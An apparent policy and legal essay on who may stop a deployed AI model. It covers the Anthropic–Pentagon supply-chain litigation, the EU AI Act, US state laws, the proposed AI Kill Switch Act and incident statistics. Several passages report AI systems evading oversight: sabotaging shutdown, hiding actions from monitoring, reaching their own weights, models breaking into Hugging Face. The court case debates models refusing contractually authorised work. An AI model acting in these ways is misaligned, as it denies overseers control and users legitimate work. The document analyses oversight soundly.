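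| Early ruling | March 26: judge blocks the designation | April 8: court leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| State in November 2026 | Designation struck down | Designation in force; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to answer the accusations first. She also found that the law was aimed at hidden sabotage and did not cover a company that argued openly about contract terms. The evidence included an email that was awkward for the government. Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" about a new contract on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic and two days after Michael's own memo described it as hostile.

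The government did not defend Hegseth's order that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute supported it. But Lin did not give Anthropic a right to the Pentagon's business, and the Pentagon may still replace Claude through its normal procurement powers.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Anthropic estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all of the government's measures took effect.

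The September ruling was based on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, not on a kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent some tasks. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would design a future Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but in their view the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law in her case was different.

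Katsas was right about how models work. A model keeps its trained refusals even on a classified network that the developer cannot reach, and a refusal can have the same effect on the user as a shutdown. But nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some things. Under this ruling, whether such a refusal makes the developer a supply-chain risk seems to depend largely on what the Pentagon thinks the contract allows, and in this case the two sides were still negotiating the contract.

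The Pentagon can also test a model for refusals before accepting it, and these tests should catch an open refusal if somebody thinks to try the task. A hidden change would be harder to find. The government has a serious point that these models are opaque, since nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do. But as Lin noted, this is true of every supplier's models, so it gives no reason to single out Anthropic.

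Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions is not the danger Congress had in mind, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic had made a related argument, that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and done its damage in secret. That argument is persuasive, and it means the ruling unfortunately gives suppliers some reason to hide their doubts about a military use.

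On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. That forecast rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

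In the meantime, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the military. Other federal agencies may still use it. The Pentagon decides when to stop any classified copy that is still running.

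## What does the law require when the contract is silent?

When a contract between a developer and its deployment partner doesn't settle who has to stop a faulty model, legislation partly does. The European Union has the most detailed rules, though it has postponed most of them. Once they apply, a business that uses a dangerous AI system will have to suspend it, and the company that supplied the system will have to repair or withdraw it. A cloud company that only hosts the underlying model will have no comparable duty. American AI laws mostly require companies to report problems, and leave the decision to stop a system to the companies.

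### Roles under the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) assigns duties by role in the supply chain. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A distributor passes the system on to customers. A deployer uses the system in its own work, so a deployment partner such as AWS is usually not a deployer under the Act. A bank that assesses loan applications with an AI system is a deployer, while the cloud company that runs the model inside that system is normally just a supplier.

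The Act's strictest duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit. General-purpose models such as Claude or GPT have separate rules, and they come under the high-risk rules only when somebody builds them into a high-risk system or uses them as one. The company with the heaviest duties is therefore often a software firm that has never trained a large model and has no access to the servers that run the one it uses.

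### What applies now, and what the EU postponed

The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, including employment, education and credit assessment, now have until December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, has until August 2, 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 20* gives both dates for the provider's duty to correct a faulty system. The same dates apply to the stop function, the distributor's duties, the rules on changes of role and the deployer's duty to suspend, because *Article 113* of the amended Act postpones those sections together.

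The Commission's power over general-purpose models has applied since August 2, 2026. National regulators formally gained their powers over risky systems on the same day, but they can barely use them against a credit-scoring system while the rules that classify it as high-risk are on hold.

Until December 2027, a bank that finds a fault has no duty under Article 26 to suspend the system, though banking, discrimination or data protection law may well require it to act. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An old scoring system might therefore never come under these rules.

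### A fault in a credit-scoring system

Suppose it is 2028, and a software company has built a credit-scoring system on a general-purpose model that a cloud company hosts. Thirty banks use the system, and one of them bought it through a local IT firm. After an update, a loan officer at that bank notices that the system has started giving lower scores to applicants born abroad.

The bank has to act first. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. The bank does not have to prove the fault, but it decides whether it has reason for concern, and Perez points out that the duty gives it no independent means of finding risks. A bank that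 never compares scores by country of birth may therefore find no risk to report.

Under the Act, a deployer, such as a bank, that uses a high-risk system to evaluate people's creditworthiness must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Banks may satisfy the Act's monitoring duty by following existing rules on their internal governance, but this does not obviously excuse them from suspending a system they no longer trust.

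The bank should be able to suspend the system easily. Article 14 requires the provider to include a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, but for a lender it would presumably mean that pending applications go to a human loan officer and that nobody is automatically refused because the score is missing. Pressing the button would not reopen applications the bank has already refused. A rejected applicant may ask for an explanation and complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account but need not stop the system.

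If the software company then has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 obliges it to immediately bring the system into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform its distributors and the banks. The company can therefore leave the system running at the other 29 banks while it works on a repair. Those banks have to decide for themselves whether the company's warning gives them reason to suspend the system.

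The duty is weaker if the company believes its system still complies. It might argue, for example, that overall accuracy matches what it promised its customers. The European Commission's *Article 20* still requires the company to investigate a risk with the bank that reported it and to inform the regulator. But the company has no immediate duty to disable a system that meets the requirements, even if the system treats some applicants unfairly.

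The IT firm has duties too, although it probably understands the system least. Under Article 24, a distributor with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the requirements must stop supplying it. It must also correct, withdraw or recall copies it has already sold, or make sure that the provider or another responsible company does so. It must report a risk to the provider and the authorities. In practice, the IT firm would probably pass the bank's complaint to the software company and take the product off its price list.

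The regulator supports these private duties, but slowly. If it finds that the system breaks the rules, it must give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't comply, the regulator must restrict or withdraw the system itself. It must also require action on a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it follows every rule. Perez notes that the Act sets a deadline for the correction but none for the regulator's decision, so the 15 days might begin only after a long investigation.

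| Who | Role under the Act | Must | May | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Deployer | Suspend its own use if it has reason to see a risk; inform the others | Stop the system earlier for its own reasons | December 2, 2027 |
| Software company | Provider of the system | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules; investigate a risk | Choose which of these measures is appropriate | December 2, 2027 |
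| IT firm | Distributor | Stop supplying a non-compliant system; correct or recall it, or make sure someone does | Leave the repair to the provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Cloud company | Supplier | Give the software company the help set out in a written agreement | Stop the model, if its contracts allow | December 2, 2027 |
| Developer of the model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Carry out measures the Commission demands | Ask the cloud company to stop the model | August 2, 2026 |
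| National regulator | Market surveillance authority | Order a correction once it finds a breach, and act if the company does not | Set a shorter deadline | August 2, 2026, with little effect on credit scoring before December 2027 |
| European Commission | Supervisor of general-purpose models | No fixed duty to stop a model | Demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it | August 2, 2026 |

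The bank is the deployer here, because it uses the system. The cloud company is not the system's distributor, because it supplies a model and not the scoring product. Leaving the cloud company out of both roles seems sensible for a fault in one product, because thousands of other customers may be using the same model for harmless work. It is less sensible if the update damaged the model itself, because other lenders' systems may then have the same fault, and their makers may not know that they share a model with the bank's supplier.

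Perez describes the European arrangement as a chain of notifications. The Act sets out whom each company must inform, but it doesn't coordinate what they do or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. In the example, every company could send its notice on time while one bank's forgotten test installation went on rejecting applicants.

### Written agreements and changes of role

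From December 2027, Article 25 will require the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. As Perez observes, the article does not specify what the companies owe each other when somebody must stop the system. A lawyer could argue that the agreement must cover any help the provider needs to disable a faulty system, because disabling it is one of the provider's duties under Article 20. But the software company needs little help to disable its own product, because it can stop sending requests to the model. The argument would not give it a right to have the model switched off for everyone.

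A bank itself becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the scoring system, modifies it substantially, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The last of these is probably the easiest to do by accident. An analyst who gives loan applications to a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a score might make the bank a provider without its legal department knowing.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of the bank's system, but it must still cooperate with the bank and give it information and reasonable technical access. It does not have this duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and a sentence in a usage policy may be enough to specify this.

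Perez objects that the duty to act can move to the company less able to stop the system. This is only partly true of the bank, which can always stop its own scoring and has become the provider of only that system. Repairing the system is harder than stopping it, because the bank cannot retrain the model or find out whether other customers have the same fault.

### The Commission's power over the model itself

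Under Article 93 of the Act, only the European Commission, not a national regulator, may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion.

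This power suits a case like the model that writes code for attacks on hospital networks, but the Commission is very unlikely to use it over one bank's loan decisions. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the hospital-attack model from the European market. But Article 93 is addressed to the model's provider, so on Amazon Bedrock the developer would have to ask AWS to carry out the withdrawal.

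European law can therefore require a developer to do something that only its partner can do. A cloud company would probably cooperate, as AWS did in June 2026. But if it wanted to examine the evidence first, or doubted the developer's authority to order a stop, the developer could be fined and would have no way to comply on its own. This gives developers a strong reason to put a stop clause in their contracts with European hosts, even though the Act does not require one.

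### American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Under California's law, the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under New York's, they go to a unit of the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours.

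Neither law gives the recipient of a report the power to stop the model. An official who receives an alarming report can ask the developer what it intends to do, but Perez adds that neither law ensures that the recipient has the technical knowledge to judge the answer. The reports may still be useful, since a developer that has told the state about a danger in writing will find it harder to explain later why it did nothing. But the duty to report falls on the company that trained the model, so these laws don't require a cloud company that sees the danger first to report it.

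Perez concludes that no American law written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to stop a running system. His survey does not cover Illinois's SB 315, so his conclusion may not hold for that law. Executive Order 14409 does not create this power.

California has one law, the AI Transparency Act, that can force a developer to cut off a partner, although it concerns the labelling of AI output. Since August 2, 2026, it has required certain AI systems to be able to mark their output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a company licensing its system has removed this ability, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, and the state's attorney general or certain local government lawyers can ask a court to order it to stop.

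This rule has most of what the safety laws lack: a trigger that both companies can check, a deadline in hours, and obligations that bind the partner as well as the developer, regardless of their contract. California has applied it to missing labels but not to a model that helps people attack hospitals, perhaps because a missing label is much easier to prove than a danger.

Other state laws protect individual users without requiring companies to stop an AI system. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none of these laws requires them to end the conversation. In Colorado, from January 2027, a person harmed by certain automated decisions may ask for a human to review the result "to the extent commercially reasonable". A rejected borrower could have the decision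 reviewed while the lender kept using the scoring system for other applicants.

American regulators can sometimes use general consumer law to make a company delete a model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. It also ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models derived from customers' images, and barred the chain from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. Perez considers this approach promising for AI because it targets the model itself. But the FTC relies on the company's sworn statement that it has deleted everything, and a copy of a model is easy to keep and hard to find.

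### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal proposal on shutdown followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill had not become law when Perez reviewed it in October.

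Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* sets out how an order would work:

- The Secretary of Homeland Security first has to determine that a covered incident has occurred. Examples include a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage also counts.
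- The order must be proportionate. Officials could start with limits on access or computing power, or disable one ability, before they suspend the whole system.
- The company operating the system carries out the order as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the weights and records, notify users where possible and confirm that it has acted.
- Officials may check by audit or on-site inspection, but they get no direct access to the company's servers.

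The confirmation requirement would fill one of the gaps in the European rules. The bill's effect is less clear when two companies run the same model. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and it applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A large cloud company that runs its own copy might meet all of these conditions, and officials could send it an order directly. A smaller host of the same model would fall below the revenue threshold, so the developer would have to stop that copy by whatever means its contract allowed.

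The thresholds may also miss the kind of incident that prompted the bill. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. A model still in testing has no outside users and earns nothing, so it would not be covered if the revenue test applies to each model separately. The bill would not clearly have authorised the withdrawal of Fable 5 either, because the listed incidents concern a system that escapes control or causes serious harm, while officials were worried about people getting past Fable 5's safeguards.

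A company that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the emergency fine would quickly ruin it. But a company that earned $100 million a day from a model ($36.5 billion a year) might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days while it contested the order.

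Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyberattack. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable, because the secretary has to consult two other officials and make a formal finding, while software agents can do damage in minutes. But it counts mainly against relying on government orders. A duty to keep a working switch would also help the company's own staff, who would probably notice the problem first.

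An earlier, broader California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every derivative under their control, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. In some circumstances the requirement also applied to operators of large computing clusters, so it could have covered both the developer and the company that owned the machines. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a risk that most such laws don't address.

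### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez found that the AI system was not stopped in about 80% of incidents. His data came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He took 1,480 incidents and set aside 80 of them to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether somebody could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements by his own judgement and by rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

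In 972 of these, nobody and nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. The other 241 incidents divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

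Platforms and cloud providers therefore stopped fewer than 3% of the harmful systems. Many of the others probably ran on their makers' own equipment or had no host that knew about the harm, so the figure does not show that platforms and cloud providers refused to help.

The 80% figure depends partly on what counts as a stop. A security robot in a shopping mall knocked over a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop, because the harm was already over. Many other harms also end before anyone could react, yet Perez classed no incident as impossible to stop even in principle. If better sensors could have prevented a crash, Perez treats them as a missing means of stopping the car. That is defensible, but it makes stopping look more achievable than it was for the people involved.

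The database also includes only reported incidents. A company that quietly shuts down a faulty system before it hurts anyone probably won't appear, so the true share of stopped systems may well be higher. Perez acknowledges this, but he also resolved doubtful cases against his own argument. The opposite choice would raise the figure from 80% to about 86%.

### Missing authority and missing means

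In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but either the authority or the technology for it was missing. Perez classed 506 of these as legal or institutional gaps, meaning that the practical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to require their use. In the remaining 126, the technology had not yet been built.

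The missing element was legal in 92% of the cases of economic harm, the group closest to the bank's credit scores, but in only 20% of the cases of physical harm. It was legal in 14% of the cases involving agents, which carry out several steps with little supervision. A new law that only assigned authority would therefore help more with unfair loan decisions than with an agent that has broken into another company's network.

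The total of 506 legal gaps is weaker evidence than it looks because Perez decided in advance to count harm from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Claude mentioned this rule in its reasons for 331 of the 506 cases. Without those cases, 175 legal gaps remain against 126 technical ones, and the legal share falls from 80% to 58%. The rule is reasonable, since a duty to remove a deepfake would help its victim, but a deepfake on a social network has little to do with whether a cloud company must stop a developer's model.

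The classification of what could have been stopped is also unreliable. The two language models agreed on it in only 60% of incidents, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. When Perez checked 24 cases on which they had agreed, mostly difficult ones, he changed five. There is no measure of agreement for the division between legal and technical gaps. The contrast between economic and physical harm is probably large enough to hold despite these errors, but the agent figure is based on only 35 incidents.

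### Forty instruments and seven binding rules

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. This count makes such rules look somewhat rarer than they are, because thirteen of the forty are the companion-chatbot laws, which are very similar, and several others, such as the OECD's principles and the developers' own safety frameworks, were never meant to bind anyone. Counting the chatbot laws as one entry raises the share from 7 in 40 to 7 in 28.

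The Asian laws give officials more direct power than the European one. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because many agencies share the power and none is responsible for preparing to use it. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the competent agency order a suspension or recall when necessary. Vietnamese deployers only have to record the incident, report it and help with the repair, whereas a European deployer will have to suspend its own use.

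None of the seven sets out a full procedure for a stop that involves several companies. Perez found no rule on the order in which the companies should act or on when the system may return to service, and almost none on what they must preserve. None of the forty instruments is addressed to the hubs through which companies distribute models. A developer and a cloud company will have to write their own rules on who calls whom, who turns off which copy and who approves the restart.

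## How should the authority be divided and written down?

When a cloud company runs its own copy of a developer's model, the best general rule is probably that both companies must approve a release, either may stop the model for a limited time, and both must approve restarting it. Simple arithmetic supports this rule but also shows how it could fail. The companies still have to write down who decides, how quickly and on what evidence.

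### Two approvals to release, one to stop

People who review projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares how these mistakes arise in a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, and in a polyarchy, where any one of several decision-makers can approve a project alone.

Suppose the developer and the cloud company each review a new model. Each approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If a release needs both approvals, 81% of safe models are released (0.9 × 0.9), but only 4% of unsafe ones (0.2 × 0.2). If one approval is enough, a model is held back only when both companies reject it, so 99% of safe models and 36% of unsafe ones are released.

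Requiring a second approval blocks more safe models as well as more unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 10 of them unsafe, one reviewer would release 81 safe models and 2 unsafe ones, while two would release about 73 safe models and 0.4 unsafe ones. The second reviewer blocks five safe models for each unsafe one, which is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model does more than five times as much damage as blocking a safe one. A model that writes code for attacks on hospitals would easily do that much damage, but one that is occasionally rude may not. The companies could therefore require two approvals only above an agreed level of capability.

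The arithmetic favours letting either company stop the model alone. Suppose each company independently recognises 70% of real faults and raises a false alarm over 5% of harmless reports. If either company may stop the model, they stop it for 91% of real faults and 9.75% of harmless reports. If both must agree, they stop it for only 0.25% of harmless reports, but also for only 49% of real faults.

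Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many needless stops, because most reports don't concern real faults. If the companies receive 1,000 reports a year and 20 concern real faults, the either-company rule leads to about 18 justified stops and 96 needless ones. Almost two needless shutdowns a week would ruin most products. Letting either company stop the model therefore makes sense only if most alarms lead to a milder response, such as blocking one kind of request for a few hours, and full suspensions require better evidence.

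### When the second reviewer copies the first

These figures assume that the companies make independent mistakes. In practice, a cloud company may read the developer's test report, find it convincing and approve the model without doing much testing of its own. The table shows what happens if the partner adopts the developer's verdict in half of all cases.

| Rule | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Real faults stopped | Harmless reports that cause a stop |
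|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company decides | 90% | 20% | 70% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 4% | 49% | 0.25% |
| Either may act | 99% | 36% | 91% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree, partner copies half the time | 85.5% | 12% | 59.5% | 2.6% |
| Either may act, partner copies half the time | 94.5% | 28% | 80.5% | 7.4% |

With this much copying, the second approval stops only half as many unsafe releases as it would if the partner did its own work. If the partner always copies the developer, the second approval delays releases without stopping any unsafe ones.

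Two reviewers can also do worse than one. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone would let through 20% of unsafe models. If two reviewers each relax because the other is checking, and each lets through 50%, then 25% get past both. Something like this may have happened when Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular both overlooked a faulty test environment for about three months.

The partner should run its own tests, preferably on its own product and with attacks the developer has not seen. It need not do this for every small update. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh the benefit of additional evaluations against their cost, and for a weekly bug fix, the cost of a full second review would probably exceed the benefit.

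### The unilateralist's curse

Letting any one company release a model alone becomes more dangerous as the number of companies grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning parties can each take an action alone, the one most optimistic about the outcome decides for everyone.

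In their model, each party estimates the value of an action and acts if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one party mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N parties does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single party acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party does so is 29% with two parties and about 50% with four. Four is a realistic number, since Anthropic sold Fable 5 on its own service and through three large clouds. The real risk may be higher, because these figures are based on the assumption that everyone acts for the common good, while a company that earns money from a launch has a reason to be optimistic about it.

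The same mathematics counts against giving everybody a veto. Bostrom and colleagues extend the curse to cases where any one party can spoil something good. If a model is worth keeping (a true value of +1) and four companies can each shut it down everywhere, there is again about a 50% chance that one of them wrongly does so. If all four had to approve a model before it could launch anywhere, only 66% of safe models would be approved.

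A partner's powers should therefore cover only its own platform. AWS, for example, could refuse or suspend a Claude model on Bedrock, but could not keep it off Google Cloud. Only the developer has a reason to stop every copy, because the weights are the same everywhere. A partner that finds a fault should have to tell the developer at once, and the developer should have to decide quickly whether to stop the other copies.

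Bostrom and colleagues recommend that the parties begin by sharing their data and reasoning. This conflicts with the need for independent reviews, since a partner that has read the developer's conclusions will tend to agree with them. The companies can do both if each writes down its verdict before they exchange evidence, and they make the final decision after the exchange.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the discussion site GreaterWrong, disputes that the curse is a serious problem and notes that the original paper concedes that history does not clearly support its principle. This is a fair objection to a general duty to conform, but a weaker one to a veto limited to one platform, because a developer whose model AWS refuses can still sell it elsewhere. An exclusive contract would remove that option, so a partner that refuses a model should lose any exclusive right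 to it.

### The cost of an easy stop

A company that can stop its partner's product may do so for commercial reasons. Many developers compete with the cloud providers that sell their models. OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor ended in a new contract with better terms for OpenAI. The power to suspend a model at an hour's notice would be much more useful in such a negotiation than the power to suspend it at 76 days' notice.

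The best protection may be a rule of equal treatment. A developer that orders a partner to suspend a model would also have to suspend the same version on its own service, unless the fault exists only in the partner's copy. The developer then could not use the stop to win the partner's customers for that model. The rule would make a false safety claim much more expensive, but it would not prevent every abuse, because a developer with a newer model to sell might willingly give up the old one for a week.

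Needless stops also hurt users who depend on the model. Perez points out that even stopping an escalator can injure its riders. In a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can cause the chemical leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in stages. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes needs another way to do that work before the model is shut off, and someone has to arrange it before an emergency.

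These problems are good reasons to limit how long one company alone can keep a model off. They are much weaker reasons to require both companies' consent before anyone can stop it, because a company that underestimates the danger could then always keep the model running.

### How drug companies divide the same decisions

A company that owns a medicine often pays another company to manufacture it. The two sign a quality agreement, which sets out who is responsible for each step that affects the product's quality. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016), explains how to use these agreements to comply with the manufacturing rules. The guidance is not binding, as the law firm Duane Morris notes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Quality Agreements in Arrangements for Contract Manufacturing* (2017), but the manufacturing rules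 are.

*New FDA Guidance Recommends Use of Quality Agreements to Define Contract Responsibilities* (Gaffney, 2013) reported that in May 2013 the FDA sent warning letters to at least five dietary supplement companies for failing to ensure the final quality of products that contractors made for them.

Under American drug rules, the product's owner makes the final decision on release. Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA finalises contract manufacturing quality agreement guidance* (2016) quotes the guidance as making the owner's quality unit "legally responsible for approving or rejecting" the contractor's products, including for final release. The owner cannot delegate this decision, even by a quality agreement, according to training slides from the Food and Drug Law Institute (2017). But the contractor's own quality unit also decides whether to release or reject the result of each operation it performs.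 A batch therefore has to satisfy both companies, and both know that the owner makes the final decision.

The owner also cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the contractor. According to BioPharma Dive's *FDA finalizes quality guidelines for contract manufacturers*, inspectors who find problems at the contractor's factory may decide to inspect the owner too, and the owner may have broken the rules by failing to supervise the contractor.

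A quality agreement should cover at least its scope, its effective dates, how disputes are settled, each party's responsibilities and how changes are controlled. *Finally*, from the trade news site GMP Compliance, quotes the FDA as calling the sections on responsibilities and changes the most critical. Those sections would matter just as much for AI, where a developer may change its model every few weeks. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Quality Agreement Guidance* (2016) explains that the FDA recommends keeping quality agreements separate from the companies' other contracts because it reads them during inspections.

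European rules assign the release decision to an individual. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a Qualified Person, who must meet legal requirements for training and experience, certifies each batch before it goes on sale. Under the recall provisions in Chapter 8 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, a contract for outsourced work should specify who assesses a defect, who decides what to do about it, and how to reach the people responsible at each company. Companies should also check periodically that their recall arrangements work, including outside office hours. The American list of minimum sections has no separate heading for recalls, so companies there would normally assign recall duties in the section on responsibilities.

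AI companies could copy much of this, but AI models differ from drugs in several ways. A batch of tablets is finished when it leaves the factory, and a laboratory can test a sample against a written specification. Nobody can write such a specification for a "safe" model, and a fault may appear only after millions of people have used the model for a month.

The business relationship also differs. A contract manufacturer usually makes a drug for the owner to sell. A cloud company sells the model to its own customers, may own part of the developer and may offer competing models, so it has more reasons than a manufacturer to disagree with the developer about a recall. Drug inspectors can ask to see the quality agreement, but no regulator routinely examines the contract between Anthropic and Amazon. The law does not prevent a developer from giving up its say over release by contract.

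A hosted AI model is easier to withdraw than a faulty drug, because a cloud company can turn the model off within hours, whereas packets of the drug have to come back from thousands of pharmacies. This advantage disappears when a developer publishes the model's weights, according to *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* from Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil society organizations.

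### The "deployment corrections" proposal

The most detailed plan for stopping a released model comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, argue that tests before release will miss some catastrophic risks, partly because users find new ways to extend a model afterwards. Developers should therefore prepare five kinds of correction:

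- Restrict certain users, or allow only users on an approved list.
- Limit how often people can use the model.
- Remove or weaken an ability or a feature, for example by filtering dangerous outputs.
- Forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes applications.
- Shut the model down.

The developer can combine these. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company lets users send more requests per hour, and people start running networks of agents that steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everybody except customers such as emergency services, and raises it again several months later.

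O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages. The developer first prepares by listing the threats, setting thresholds for action and arranging fallbacks for customers. It then monitors the model, carries out a correction if needed, and finally repairs the model and decides whether to bring it back. They want an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, ideally with help from outside testers.

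They advise developers to "carefully address situations in which partnering entities have access to model weights" and to require those partners to comply with the developer's decisions to correct a model. They also want developers and cloud companies to share a plan that records each side's information, tools and responsibilities, and when each must inform the other. Contracts that promise customers a minimum uptime should make an exception for emergencies, since a developer might otherwise restore a dangerous model to avoid penalties.

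O'Brien and colleagues deliberately do not recommend how to divide the authority to stop a model, but they mention some precedents. In Toyota's factories, any worker on the line can pull a cord to pause production. During the COVID-19 vaccine trials, companies paused when a participant fell ill, an independent safety board investigated, and regulators reviewed the board's recommendation before a trial resumed. Stopping is easy in both cases, but the vaccine companies needed other people's agreement to start again.

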